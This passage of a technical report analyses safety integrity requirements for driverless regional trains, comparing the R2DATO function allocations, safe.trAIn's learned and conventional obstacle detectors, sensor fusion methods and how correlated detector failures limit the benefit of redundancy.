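|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate traction and braking (ADM) | Train moves while passengers are boarding | Door interlock, automatic holding brake, ETCS roll-away protection | 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |
| Start door opening (ADM) | Doors open outside a safe area | Vehicle control system blocks opening while the train is running | 10⁻⁹ | SIL 4 |
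| Monitor fire alarm (APM) | Wrong or missing reaction to a fire | Fire-resistant materials, places for evacuation, rescue plans | 10⁻⁵ | Basic integrity |

The level a function needs depends on how severe an accident could be and on which other barriers remain if the function fails. Monitoring a fire alarm needs only the lowest level because railways have several measures that limit a fire even if the software does nothing. Opening the doors needs the highest level. The existing barriers stop the doors from opening on a moving train, but they do not check that a stationary train is at a platform. Foreste and colleagues propose that train protection should check this too.

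That check is one of many barriers that do not exist yet. Others include an automatic response to fire, a way for passengers to speak to the control centre, and a check by train protection on train data from another source. The annexes link barriers to functions but leave the detailed calculations to a separate hazard log. If a final rate relies on a proposed barrier, the function will need a higher integrity level until that barrier exists.

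Some existing barriers also assume a driver. When a passenger pulls the alarm today, the driver receives a warning, and the train brakes unless the driver acknowledges it within ten seconds. A driverless train could send the alarm to a control centre, but it may have no radio connection. Foreste and colleagues point out that automatic braking could then be dangerous if the train is on fire or in a tunnel. They leave open whether the European rule can be changed.

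The claim that ETCS completely controls overspeed holds only if ETCS has received correct data. A driver normally enters details such as the train's length and braking ability. When the data arrive automatically or remotely, the safety case must also cover how they are delivered and checked. This helps to explain why moving data can be a demanding task. In the repository, acquiring the description of the line ahead and matching it to the train's route both have a final rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is SIL 4.

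### The unresolved integrity of the driving module

Foreste and colleagues could not confirm the R2DATO designers' assumption that basic integrity would be enough for the entire ADM. Of the 14 driving functions in their final list, seven need at least SIL 1, five need only basic integrity and two have no effect on safety. Besides traction and door opening, the functions above basic integrity include checking the conditions for departure and requesting the holding brake, both at SIL 2.

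The assumption matters because the same ADM is supposed to work at GoA2, GoA3 and GoA4. At GoA2, a driver can notice that the train is about to leave too early or that the doors are opening in the wrong place. Without a driver, there is one less barrier against software mistakes. If the GoA4 version therefore needs SIL 2 or SIL 4 functions, suppliers would have to redevelop a GoA2 unit built to basic integrity, at much greater cost. Railways that only want GoA2 would then either pay for integrity they do not need or use a different product, which would undermine the aim of having one interchangeable module.

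Foreste and colleagues suggest three ways to keep the ADM at basic integrity:

1. Find and document existing barriers that the analysis has overlooked.
2. Add independent barriers elsewhere on the vehicle.
3. Let the APM, which has to meet safety requirements anyway, supervise the hazardous outputs of the ADM.

The third option applies the separation rule within conventional software. The complicated part, which balances timetable, energy and comfort, could stay at basic integrity, while a smaller checking function would handle safety. The checker would need its own reliable information about speed, doors and position, because it could not detect an ADM error caused by data they shared.

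A checker that can only stop the train is also not always enough, because a train on fire in a tunnel should usually keep moving until it reaches a place where passengers can get out. If the ADM's traction control fails during the fire, the train may not get there. Foreste and colleagues therefore ask whether the ADM should become safety-related or the APM should take over traction commands after a fire alarm, but they do not settle the question.

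An earlier European project, X2Rail-4, identified safety problems with the driving functions in version 0.3.0 of the specification. Its safety analysts gave the designers a list of hazards but otherwise had little contact with them, and some of the problems were still unresolved in version 1.0.0. The December 2025 revision of D8.3 adds a table linking functions, requirements and hazards, which should make such problems easier to follow up. It still recommends a dedicated task force of designers and safety experts for the ADM.

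The annex of final rates gives 10⁻⁷ per hour, or SIL 2, for choosing an evaluated reaction to an incident, but has no entry for choosing a reflexive one. An obstacle close ahead would presumably need a reflexive reaction. The integrity required of the software between detection and emergency braking therefore remains open, in addition to that required of perception.

### Sorting AI by technology and use

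D8.3 assigns integrity levels without asking whether a function uses AI. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Functional safety and AI systems*, addresses that question by classifying an AI component in two ways. One classification concerns how well established methods can deal with the technology:

- Class I technology can be developed and reviewed under existing functional safety standards.
- Class II technology cannot fully meet those standards, but developers can identify the properties it needs and suitable methods for achieving them.
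- Class III technology has no known set of methods that would do this adequately.

The other classification is based on how the AI is used. Levels A1 and A2 cover AI used in a safety-related system during operation. At A1, the AI can make automated decisions about the system's function, whereas at A2 it cannot, for example because it only supports diagnosis. Levels B1 and B2 make a similar distinction for AI used as a development tool. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but may affect it indirectly, for instance by increasing how often it is needed. At level D, the AI has no effect on safety because the designers have segregated it sufficiently.

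A learned component that advises the ADM on saving energy might qualify for level C if independent barriers limited how far the ADM could follow bad advice. It would reach level D only if the designers could show that bad advice had no effect on safety. An obstacle detector whose output decides whether the train brakes belongs at level A1, however much conventional equipment surrounds it. A large neural network also does not fit Class I, because of the problems with traceability and code coverage described earlier.

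Meller and colleagues used the scheme to provisionally classify automated driving with AI-based perception. They emphasise the technical report's warning that functional safety becomes very difficult when learned parameters are too complex for people to understand, analyse and verify. In response, the project divided the perception problem into smaller parts that developers could build, verify and validate separately, applied traditional safety methods wherever possible, and reduced the complexity the learned component has to handle.

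The separation rule also applies to perception, where learning is hardest to avoid. Finding the rails, finding a person and deciding whether that person is in danger can be separate tasks with separate tests, and some of them may not need machine learning. Separating them helps only if the interfaces are clear and the tests also cover how the parts behave together. For example, a person detector can pass its own test, but the system can still misjudge the danger if another component wrongly places the person on the neighbouring track.

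TR 5469 provides guidance but sets no requirements that an assessor could use to certify a train. ISO and IEC began work on a successor, the technical specification TS 22440, to supply them. Until assessors have settled requirements and experience applying them, a TR 5469 classification can help identify difficulties, but it cannot replace evidence that the detector works.

### An earlier architecture for trains on open track

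Jan Peleska and colleagues proposed a similar separation before safe.trAIn finished. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) summarises that architecture and extends it for low-speed GoA4 freight trains. Signalling still gives the train its movement authority. The main safety-relevant AI component is an obstacle detection module, which reports to a control kernel. Conventional software decides how to react to an obstacle and when a sensor or detector failure requires the train to leave fully autonomous operation.

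The division also determines which standard applies to which part. Peleska and colleagues argue that engineers can specify, verify and certify the reactions and changes of operating mode under the usual railway standards, EN 50128 and EN 50129. Those standards do not cover functions whose behaviour depends on training data, so the researchers used ANSI/UL 4600 for obstacle detection. This American standard on the safety of autonomous products comes from work on road vehicles, but its developers intend it for other autonomous systems too, with revised checklists if necessary.

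They concluded from a qualitative evaluation that system-level certification was feasible for autonomous metro and freight trains in an open environment. That is a useful result about the structure of a safety case, but ANSI/UL 4600 sets no numerical integrity targets, so the evaluation could not show that a particular detector was reliable enough. The 2023 paper adds a numerical target of 10⁻⁷ missed obstacles per hour, which it associates with SIL 3.

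Gleirscher and colleagues conclude from published performance data that a single neural-network detector cannot meet this target. Their design uses two detection channels, preferably with conventional image processing in one of them, and treats the track as blocked if either channel reports an obstacle. Their analysis of the remaining risk depends heavily on the two channels failing independently.

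Several conditions limit what the work can show about a regional passenger train. The authors justify their target partly by arguing that a collision with a freight train endangers fewer people than one with a passenger train. They also limit the speed to 120 km/h because they found no reliable published failure probabilities for camera-based detection on faster trains. They assume that SIL 4 software development leaves no systematic faults in the voters, communication links and other parts of the module. SIL 4 development makes such faults much less likely but does not prove that there are none.

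### SIL 2 or SIL 3 for obstacle detection?

safe.trAIn arrived at a different level from Gleirscher and colleagues, although both refer to ATO-Risk for support. Meller and colleagues equate the project's 1% miss rate with SIL 2 and say that ATO-Risk confirmed this. Gleirscher and colleagues cite the same study for SIL 3 as the strictest level and add that it allows a weaker one under certain technical and operating conditions.

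Part of the difference comes from using different scales. IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard that safe.trAIn chose for its safety demonstration, has a separate scale for functions needed no more than once a year. On that scale, SIL 2 covers failure probabilities from 0.1% to 1% per demand, so the project's target is at the lenient end. The target of 10⁻⁷ per hour uses the other scale, which measures failures over time.

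The two can be compared by assuming an encounter rate. If a train meets one relevant obstacle in 10,000 hours, as in the earlier illustration, a limit of 10⁻⁷ misses per hour allows a miss rate of

10⁻⁷ ÷ 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻³, or 0.1%.

That is ten times stricter than safe.trAIn's target. A 1% miss rate falls in the SIL 1 range at this encounter rate, so the same detector can be rated SIL 2 on one scale and SIL 1 on the other. A specification has to state the miss rate, the assumed encounter rate and the scale, because a developer cannot work out what to build from the label alone.

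### AutomatedTrain: a limited task for a real train

In September 2026, the German AutomatedTrain project demonstrated a driverless Siemens Mireo, a regional multiple-unit train, on runs between a depot and a station at up to 40 km/h. The train has an Advanced Vital Vehicle Operation unit. In railway engineering, "vital" describes equipment on which safety depends, so the name suggests that the unit is part of the conventional, safety-related design.

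The choice of task is a safety measure. At the deceleration of 1 m/s² used earlier, a train needs about 62 metres to stop from 40 km/h and about 390 metres from 100 km/h, so the detector can work at much shorter range at the lower speed. A collision would also be less severe. Trains normally make such runs without passengers, which removes many of the hazards involving doors, alarms and evacuation.

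The demonstration did not test the hardest part of a regional service. Runs at 40 km/h cannot show that a train would detect a person or a fallen tree early enough at line speed, or that it would deal safely with passengers between stations. A successful demonstration also does not establish a 1% miss rate.

### An allocation of functions

The table combines the R2DATO analysis with the targets for obstacle detection. The levels for the ADM, the APM and the repository come from D8.3 and are not approved requirements. The assignment to conventional components is a design choice that follows from the separation rule. The function in the last row has the weakest conventional protection. Fences, level crossing equipment and rules for track workers reduce the number of obstacles the train encounters, but if the detector misses a tree on the line, no train protection system will stop the train.

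| Function | Type of component | Integrity required | Barrier behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforce speed limits and movement authority | Conventional (ETCS) | SIL 4 | None of equal strength; depends on correct train and line data |
| Control traction and braking | Conventional (ADM) | SIL 2; the designers had assumed basic integrity | ETCS, door interlock, automatic holding brake |
| Start door opening | Conventional (ADM) | SIL 4 | Vehicle control system blocks opening at speed; platform check only proposed |
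| Supply line data and match them to the route | Conventional (repository) | SIL 4 | None listed for these two functions |
| Choose an evaluated reaction to an incident | Conventional (APM) | SIL 2 | None listed for this function |
| Choose a reflexive reaction to an incident | Conventional (APM) | No rate in D8.3 | Not determined |
| Command and supervise the horn | Conventional (APM) | SIL 1 | Training of track workers, closure of track during work |
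| Monitor the fire alarm | Conventional (APM) | Basic integrity | Fire-resistant materials, evacuation points, rescue plans |
| Detect people and large obstacles | Learned, with conventional channels where possible | SIL 2 at a 1% miss rate in safe.trAIn; SIL 3 in the freight study | No train protection; relies on a second detection channel, monitors and fallback |

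## How are learned and conventional detectors combined?

If one detector misses a person on the line, only another part of the perception system can still detect that person. The safe.trAIn partners therefore planned to run several detectors with different sensors and methods, some learned and some conventional, and to merge their results into a single model of the line ahead.

safe.trAIn's *Schlussbericht*, the final report by Meller and colleagues, divides the work into four steps. Roughly, "Detect" finds objects and track in the sensor data, "Build Scene" assembles them into a model of the surroundings, and "Analyze Scene" and "Assess Situation" work out what the model means for the train. Monitoring runs alongside all four. The structure follows the JDL model, a long-established scheme for combining sensor data. R2DATO's architecture work package has accepted it as a reference architecture,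 so it may influence other European designs.

### From sensors to detectors

Suppose a person in a dark coat is standing between the rails at dusk, 200 metres ahead of a train running at 60 km/h. At the deceleration of 1 m/s² used earlier, the train needs about 139 metres to stop. That leaves 61 metres, or less than four seconds, to detect the person, determine that they are on the train's own track and decide to brake.

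Zeller's block diagram starts with four data sources: lidar, a camera, satellite positioning and a map. The camera records the detail needed to recognise a person, but it depends on available light and does not measure distance directly. Lidar supplies its own light and measures distance well, but its resolution is low. If its beams are 0.1° apart, they are about 35 centimetres apart at 200 metres, so only about seven hit a standing adult. At 50 metres, about 110 do. A dark coat also reflects less of each pulse. Satellite positioning and the map provide no information about the person, but they help establish where the track runs.

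safe.trAIn developed more than one learned detector for people. One uses panoptic segmentation, in which a neural network assigns every pixel to a class, such as "person" or "vegetation", and also separates one person from the next. Siemens Mobility adapted it to railway scenes through active learning, a method that selects the most useful new images for training.

Another person detector uses a radial basis function (RBF) network, which has only three layers. Each unit in the middle layer holds a reference point and responds more strongly the closer the input is to it, typically according to

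response = exp(−*d*² ÷ 2σ²),

where *d* is the distance between input and reference and σ sets how quickly the response fades. The output is a weighted sum of these responses. An engineer can therefore check which references led to a detection, which is much harder in a deep network. This advantage shrinks if another network has first converted the image into features that nobody can interpret.

For large obstacles, Siemens Mobility built a detector on foundation models, which are large networks already trained on broad collections of data. This is a sensible choice because there is no complete list of possible obstacles, and a railway dataset may contain cars and fallen trees but no sofa. Magdeburg University, another project partner, looked for ways to connect the detectors to a function that flags large objects unlike anything in the training data, according to its final report (*Abschlussbericht*).

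Zeller's diagram also includes an object detector that uses no AI, but neither he nor Meller and colleagues explain how it works. A typical method would compare lidar points with the expected surface of the track bed and report any group of points that stands above it. Such a detector needs no training examples of people, and engineers can check its rules, but it cannot distinguish a person from a post.

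Conventional detectors are not always better than learned ones. *RailVQA* (2026), a paper on visual understanding for automatic trains, notes that early railway detectors often compared images or measured the apparent motion of pixels, and often produced many false alarms in noisy surroundings. Almost everything in the picture changes constantly when the train is moving, so a conventional detector is more promising with lidar, where it can work with measured shapes and distances.

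The railway software standard, EN 50716, gives designers another reason to want a conventional path. Röhrig (2025) reproduces a table from the standard in *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht*, TÜV Rheinland's final report. The table marks AI and machine learning as "not recommended" at SIL 1 to SIL 4 and makes no recommendation for or against them at basic integrity. This supports Meller and colleagues' reading of the standard over that of Thomas and Conrad. Röhrig says developers may still use AI above basic integrity if they justify it for the specific application, but that no standard package of measures achieves a given SIL.

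### Finding the track

Besides detecting a person, the system has to work out where its own track goes and which space the train will sweep through. Someone on a platform or beside the neighbouring track may be safe, and a train that braked for everyone near the line would make little progress.

At 200 metres, an error of 1° in direction shifts the estimated position sideways by 3.5 metres, nearly the distance between neighbouring tracks on many lines. Curves have a larger effect. On a curve with a radius of 1,000 metres, the track 200 metres ahead lies about 20 metres to one side of the straight line from the train, so a system that looked straight ahead would monitor the wrong area.

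safe.trAIn used a learned track detector to find the rails. The network marks the rails in the camera image, and the system converts the marks into positions in space, using the camera's calibration and constraints specific to railways. From these positions it derives the space the train needs and the warning and danger zones around it.

Satellite positioning and the digital map offer a largely separate way to locate the track. Once the train knows its position, the map shows where the line goes, even where it is too dark for the camera to record the rails. However, a positioning error of a few metres can place the train on the wrong track, and an outdated map can show a track in its old position. Siemens Mobility mapped the project's test line in Berlin-Spandau and found it particularly difficult to merge track centre lines at switches and crossings.

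Switches also make a correct map ambiguous, because it shows both branches but not which one the train will take. The signalling system normally has that information. *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (2023) notes that in the rare cases where the perception system can't get a switch's position from another source, it must determine the position from the images. At dusk, determining the switch position this way may be harder than detecting the person.

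*RailSafeNet* (Valach and Gruber, 2025), a simpler example from trams, uses neural networks to find rails and objects in video from a single camera. It then uses written rules to assess the risk by comparing distances in the image with the standard track gauge of 1,435 millimetres. For example, if the rails are 40 pixels apart at a person's feet and the person is 30 pixels from the nearest rail, the gap is about 1.1 metres. Anyone can check this arithmetic, but if the network marks a kerb as a rail, the scale and the calculated distance will be wrong.

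The track estimate in safe.trAIn is a similar weak point, because an error in it can lead the system to treat every correct detection of the person as harmless. The project carried out example failure analyses for only four components: track detection, the camera and two of the fusion stages. A second, independent estimate of the path may therefore be more useful than another object detector.

### Building one model of the surroundings

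Fusion combines the detections into an environment model, a continuously updated digital record of the surroundings. It contains the position, size and class of each object, the train's position and speed, and the course of the track. All entries have to refer to the same moment and use the same coordinate system. At 60 km/h, two measurements taken a tenth of a second apart differ by 1.7 metres merely because the train has moved.

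safe.trAIn divided fusion into three stages:

- **Low-level fusion** merges measurements of the same kind, such as the point clouds from two lidars.
- **Mid-level fusion** links two-dimensional and three-dimensional data, such as a rectangle that a camera detector has drawn around a person and the lidar points that fall inside it.
- **High-level fusion** combines finished detections from different paths and follows each object over time.

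Early merging preserves detail. Seven lidar points may mean little on their own, but they are useful if they fall inside a rectangle that the camera detector has labelled "person". However, merged paths are no longer separate. If the system examines lidar points only inside camera rectangles, it cannot use lidar to detect a person whom the camera detector has missed. At least one lidar path therefore has to reach high-level fusion without passing through the camera detector.

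High-level fusion updates positions with a Kalman filter, a standard method that predicts where an object should be and corrects the prediction with each new measurement. The size of the correction depends on the uncertainty of both. In 0.3 seconds at 60 km/h, the train covers 5 metres, so a stationary person who was 200 metres away should now be 195 metres away. Suppose this prediction has a standard deviation of 4 metres, and lidar then measures 192 metres with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The filter squares the standard deviations to obtain variances of 16 and 1, and calculates the weight of the correction:

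16 ÷ (16 + 1) ≈ 0.94

new distance ≈ 195 + 0.94 × (192 − 195) ≈ 192.2 metres.

The result is close to the lidar value because lidar was the more certain of the two. The result has a standard deviation of 0.97 metres, slightly smaller than that of the lidar measurement alone.

Repeated measurements make the estimate more precise if their errors are independent. They do not correct a constant error, such as one caused by a slightly misaligned camera. In that case, the filter's estimated uncertainty keeps shrinking even though the position is wrong.

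safe.trAIn used the Dempster-Shafer method to combine evidence about whether an object exists and what it is. With this method, a detector can assign some belief to each of "object present", "no object" and "undecided". That suits the conventional lidar detector, which can provide strong evidence that an object is present but none about its class.

### The capability matrix

The safe.trAIn project drew up a capability matrix to compare the paths through the system, each of which is a combination of sensors and detection methods. The project rated each path on several dimensions, including how well people can explain its results. Designers can use the matrix to select paths that compensate for each other's weaknesses, and to find conditions in which every path is weak, such as dense fog, where adding another path of the same kinds will not help.

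The table below applies the same idea to the person at dusk. Its entries are illustrative, not the project's own ratings. They assume that the detectors for people and large obstacles use camera images and that the other two object detectors use lidar, as the layout of Zeller's diagram suggests.

| Path | What it can contribute | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, panoptic segmentation | Recognise the outline as a person | Find a dark coat that does not stand out from the background |
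| Camera, RBF network | Give a second result that engineers can trace | Compensate for an image that is too dark |
| Camera, large-obstacle detector | Report an unfamiliar shape | Be relied on for something as small as a person |
| Lidar, conventional detector | Report an upright object and its distance, whatever the light | Identify the object as a person |
| Lidar, learned detector | Estimate the class from the shape | Recognise much shape in seven points |
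| Camera, track detector | Locate the rails close to the train | Follow them far into the dark |
| Satellite positioning and map | Show where the track runs 200 metres ahead | Detect the person, or determine how a switch is set |

The methods in the first three rows all use the camera, so one dirty lens or badly exposed image can cause all three to miss the person. Learned detectors can also share a weakness that comes from their training data. safe.trAIn trained its detectors on OSDaR23, a public set of railway sensor data, and on recordings from earlier Siemens Mobility research. If neither contains enough people in dark clothes at dusk, networks of very different design may all miss the same person. The conventional lidar detector uses neither the camera nor the training data, so it is the most valuable addition to the learned camera paths.

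### When the channels disagree

Suppose the conventional lidar detector reports an object and the camera detectors report nothing. The lidar detector puts 0.7 of its belief on "present" and leaves 0.3 undecided. The light is poor, so the camera path puts only 0.3 on "no object" and leaves 0.7 undecided. Dempster's rule multiplies the beliefs in pairs, discards the contradictory pair (present and absent) and rescales the rest:

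belief in "present" = (0.7 × 0.7) ÷ (1 − 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 0.62.

The belief in "no object" is 0.11, and 0.27 remains undecided. The fused result is therefore that an object of unknown class is probably 200 metres ahead. If the track estimate places it in the danger zone, the system can react before knowing its class, because any object there triggers a reaction.

The outcome changes completely if the camera path is overconfident. If it puts 0.9 on "no object" and leaves only 0.1 undecided, the belief in "present" falls to

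(0.7 × 0.1) ÷ (1 − 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 0.19.

The lidar data are the same, but the person has almost disappeared from the model. Adding a poor detector can therefore make the system worse if fusion gives too much weight to its failure to find anything. A detector's stated uncertainty has to reflect how often it is wrong in those conditions.

It is unclear how far safe.trAIn solved this problem. Meller and colleagues call handling uncertainty a core principle, and say that high-level fusion combines the uncertainties of the detector paths. Zeller describes determining and propagating uncertainty as "partially implemented" and gives high-level fusion as an example. Magdeburg University reports developing methods to estimate and calibrate the uncertainty of models. Yet Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, state that the project did not address demonstrating that uncertainty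 had been sufficiently reduced. These accounts are compatible if the software passed uncertainty values along but nobody showed that the values were right, which would be a serious gap in a safety case.

The fusion rule also sets how many paths must agree before the train reacts. Under OR logic, a report from one path is enough, which favours safety but means any path can cause a false alarm. AND logic requires several paths to agree, which reduces false alarms but means one path that misses an object can suppress a correct report from another. safe.trAIn combined the two to balance detection against availability, but Meller and colleagues do not say when to use each.

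A pure AND rule would be dangerous for the person at dusk, because the train would use up nearly 17 metres of its 61-metre margin every second it waited for the camera to confirm the lidar report. As a compromise, the train could start braking gently on a single report, then release the brakes if further measurements contradict it or brake fully if the margin runs out. This limits the effect of a false alarm without making the person's safety depend on the camera.

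The opposite disagreement is harder to resolve. If the camera reports a person but lidar returns no points, the person's coat may have absorbed the laser light, or the "person" may be a picture on a hoarding. The system then has only the camera's rough estimate of distance. In a third kind of disagreement, the detectors agree about the person, but the camera and map place the train's path on different tracks. The cautious response is to treat the person as endangered if either path passes through their position, although this causes some unnecessary braking near switches.

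### Other ways to combine components

Thomas and Conrad list five general measures for systems whose learned components are not reliable enough on their own:

- combining learned and conventional components, either as a "doer" and a "checker" or as a group of detectors that complement each other
- running dissimilar learned components in parallel and voting on or merging their results
- monitoring learned components during operation
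- checking results for plausibility against maps, satellite positioning or odometry, which measures the distance travelled
- testing extensively in simulation by automatically varying existing scenarios.

safe.trAIn's design includes some form of the first four. The fifth is a test method, which can reveal weaknesses in the design but does not give the train another way to find an obstacle.

The doer-checker arrangement suits driving software such as the ADM, whose commands a simpler function can check. It works less well for obstacle detection, where the dangerous output is "nothing there". To verify that output, the checker has to search the track itself, which makes it a second detector. Plausibility checks are similarly limited, because comparison with a map can expose a rail position that makes no sense but not a person the detector has missed.

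The European research project SAFEXPLAIN took a related approach in its railway case study, led by the Spanish research centre Ikerlan. SAFEXPLAIN's *Moving from automated trains to autonomous trains* (2023) describes a plan in which deep learning would detect people and obstacles on the track and in the way of the doors, and estimate their positions. The deep learning components and safety-related software would together implement the safety function. Covering the doors is useful because safe.trAIn's two protection aims cover obstacles ahead of the train but not a passenger caught in a closing door.

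SAFEXPLAIN put more emphasis on explaining individual predictions. It proposed using explanations as a diagnostic tool within a redundant system, to give the safety software some evidence of whether to trust a detection. According to CORDIS, the EU's research database, the project worked on attaching this confidence information to predictions. BSC, the Barcelona supercomputing centre that coordinated the project, describes a series of safety patterns for different levels of reliance on deep learning. This is more flexible than prescribing one architecture, since a detector that only warns staff needs less support than one that decides whether the train brakes.

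Ikerlan planned to simulate the inputs and outputs of its algorithms to avoid buying expensive equipment and recreating complex subsystems. This simulation can test whether the safety software reacts correctly when the detector reports a person, reports nothing or reports low confidence, but it cannot show how often each result would occur with a real camera at dusk.

### What safe.trAIn built

The complete safe.trAIn architecture was larger than any system the partners ran. Siemens Mobility modelled it as a "150% model", which contains more components and paths than one train would use, so that developers could select and compare different combinations. Thomas and Conrad recommend exploring possible designs systematically in this way. The detailed component diagram is blurred in the final report for confidentiality, so outsiders cannot check which paths are separate.

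| Part | State at the end of the project |
|---|---|
| Learned track detector | Implemented as a prototype |
| Learned detectors for people | Several implemented as prototypes |
| Learned detector for large obstacles | Implemented as a prototype |
| Mid-level and high-level fusion | Implemented as prototypes by Siemens AG and Siemens Mobility respectively |
| Digital map | Produced for the test line |
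| Passing on uncertainty | Partly implemented |
| Object detector without AI | Part of the architecture, but missing from Siemens Mobility's list of implemented components |
| Alternative paths for when the AI is unsure | Proposed by Magdeburg University |

The missing entry for the conventional detector matters most. It may be an omission, since other partners also contributed components and Zeller's diagram includes the detector. But if the tested system contained only learned detectors, its results provide little evidence about the combination of learned and conventional paths that the safety concept relies on.

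The simulated tests used synthetic data and recordings from a real vehicle, which approached dummies of people and cars on the test line. The partners measured precision (the share of reports that are correct) and recall for the whole system, but Meller and colleagues give no figures. Röhrig adds that missing test data delayed the project, so the independent assessors began their trial assessment late. Zeller and Schnitzer also say the project could not show that the AI was reliable in rare and difficult situations, or that synthetic images were close enough to real ones. A person in a dark coat at dusk could easily pose both problems, because developers are likely to simulate scenes they can seldom record.

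The follow-on project AutomatedTrain put a larger set of sensors on real trains. The set includes six lidars, according to *AutomatedTrain sensor set*, a page from the German rail digitalisation programme Digitale Schiene Deutschland. Siemens Mobility and Bosch Engineering were developing the obstacle detection together for a Mireo and a Stuttgart S-Bahn train. The project also planned to collect sensor data in real operation on lines around Stuttgart. Those recordings could help show whether the camera and lidar paths miss different obstacles, if someone independently establishes what was on the track.

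## How much does redundancy reduce the risk of a missed obstacle?

A second detector helps only with obstacles that the first one misses, so its value depends on how often both miss the same one. Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of obstacles. If their failures are independent, a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely, and both miss

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%.

Correlated failures make this worse. For two detectors with the same miss rate *p*, the probability that both miss is

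*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*),

where *ρ* is the correlation between their failures: 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always coincide. With *p* = 0.1 and *ρ* = 0.2, the result is 0.01 + 0.018 = 0.028, or 2.8%. A fairly weak correlation has almost tripled the number of missed obstacles.

Improving the detectors does not solve the problem:

| Miss rate of each detector | Both miss, independent | Both miss, correlation 0.2 | Reduction from the second detector, correlation 0.2 |
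|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 2.8% | 3.6 times |
| 4% | 0.16% | 0.93% | 4.3 times |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.21% | 4.8 times |

However good the detectors become, the reduction in the last column never exceeds 1 ÷ *ρ*, which here is five.

### Why detectors fail together

Two detectors can have correlated failures even if neither affects the other. Suppose one encounter in ten happens in fog, where each detector misses half the obstacles, and that each misses 5.6% in clear air. Each then misses 10% overall. Even if their failures are independent within each kind of weather, both miss

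0.1 × 0.5² + 0.9 × 0.056² ≈ 0.028,

which is again 2.8%. Most of these joint misses happen in fog.

Some conditions impair several sensors at once. Fog scatters both visible light and laser pulses, so a camera and a lidar lose range together. Low sun can blind every camera that faces it, but a radar keeps working. Two networks can also miss the same obstacle because their training data share gaps or labelling errors. If the people who labelled the images overlooked half-hidden pedestrians, both networks learn to ignore them. Labelling errors are especially hard to find when the test images contain them too, because a miss then counts as a correct result.

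A wrong map can make a correctly detected person seem harmless. If this happens in 0.5% of encounters, adding detectors cannot bring the overall miss rate below 0.5%.

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which classifies faults in cameras, lidar and radar, adds two causes that designers can easily overlook. Software can freeze or delay images before fusion, and a calibration fault can shift positions throughout the system while each sensor still appears healthy. In both cases, the fusion software combines the data as usual.

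When errors are positively correlated, the independence formula can be too cautious or too optimistic. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes that distance, poor images and partly hidden objects make it harder both to classify an object and to locate it. Both steps must succeed in that paper, and the correlation makes this more likely than the formula predicts. Redundant detectors fail only when both are wrong, which correlation also makes more likely, so the formula underestimates the risk of a missed obstacle.

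### False alarms and voting rules

The 1% and 2.8% figures assume OR logic, in which the train brakes when either detector reports an obstacle. This also causes more false alarms. If each detector raises one false alarm per 100 hours, a fleet running 200,000 hours a year would brake unnecessarily up to 4,000 times a year, compared with 2,000 for a single detector. The total is lower if some false alarms coincide.

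A road experiment shows how many false alarms can come with detecting every hazard. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) tested systems that listen for vehicles hidden from view. An existing method detected every hidden approach before the vehicle came into sight, but raised 350 false alarms per hour when there was no hazard. A new decision rule cut this to 107 per hour, but detected 88% of approaches. The figure of 107 is uncertain (95% interval 19 to 214) because there were only about six minutes of recordings without a hazard.

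The next table compares voting rules, assuming that each detector misses 10% of obstacles and raises a false alarm in 1% of empty scenes, and that false alarms are independent. The "shared fog" column extends the fog example to three detectors.

| The train brakes if an obstacle is reported by | Missed, independent | Missed, shared fog | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector, with no other fitted | 10% | 10% | 1% |
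| Either of two | 1% | 2.8% | 2% |
| Both of two | 19% | 17% | 0.01% |
| Any of three | 0.1% | 1.3% | 3% |
| At least two of three | 2.8% | 5.8% | 0.03% |
| All three | 27% | 23% | 0.0001% |

Majority voting is a compromise between OR logic, which favours safety, and AND logic, which favours availability (the share of time the train can run normally). It does better than a single detector on both. The fog column also shows that extra detectors help less when fog affects them all. Adding a third detector to an either-of-two system cuts misses tenfold if failures are independent, but only about halves them in shared fog.

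The usual shorthand for these rules can mislead because "2oo2" (two out of two) has two meanings. In IEC 61508, it means that a safety action happens only if both channels demand it. Gleirscher and colleagues use it to mean that the voter accepts a result only if both channels agree, and that the system otherwise takes the safe option. Their 2oo2 module therefore reports an obstacle if either channel does. The IEC meaning corresponds to the "both of two" row, which has a 19% miss rate.

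Designers can also vote over time, by comparing successive images from the same detector. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a road system whose tracker drops an object only after nine consecutive misses, so one missed image is not a missed obstacle. If the detector missed 10% of images independently, nine misses in a row would occur once in a billion sequences. But successive images look much alike. *Persistent self-supervised learning principle* (2016), a paper on obstacle avoidance by a robot, models this by giving the detector a probability *s* of simply repeating its last result. After one miss, the probability of another is

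*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − recall).

With *s* = 0.9 and a recall of 90%, the probability of another miss after a miss is 0.91, and the probability of nine misses in a row is 0.1 × 0.91⁸ ≈ 4.7%. Looking again therefore helps much less than it would if the misses were independent, when the probability would be 0.1⁹ = 10⁻⁹.

### A worked assessment for a freight train

The freight-train study by Gleirscher and colleagues is an early attempt to calculate what redundancy achieves on a driverless train. Its analysis of the two-channel design described earlier has five steps:

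1. **Find the causes of a miss.** A fault tree traces how a module with two channels could report "no obstacle" when there is one. Either both channels fail, or they disagree and the voter mishandles the disagreement.
2. **Estimate the miss rate of each channel.** Separate statistical tests cover the neural network and the conventional image processing.
3. **Show that the channels fail independently.** They have separate cameras, processor boards, power supplies and wiring, and a statistical test compares how they interpret images.
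4. **Calculate the miss rate of the module.** A Markov model, which describes the module as a set of states with rates of moving between them, gives this as a function of the two channels' miss rates.
5. **Combine three modules.** A further voter brakes the train immediately unless all three modules agree.

Published results suggested that neither kind of channel could achieve a miss rate below 2%, so the worked example assumes 4%. It also assumes that an obstacle or a spell of degraded sensor data occurs twice in 24 hours. Multiplying the miss rates by this frequency gives the hazard rates:

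| Configuration | Probability of a miss | Missed obstacles per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 4% | 3.3 × 10⁻³ |
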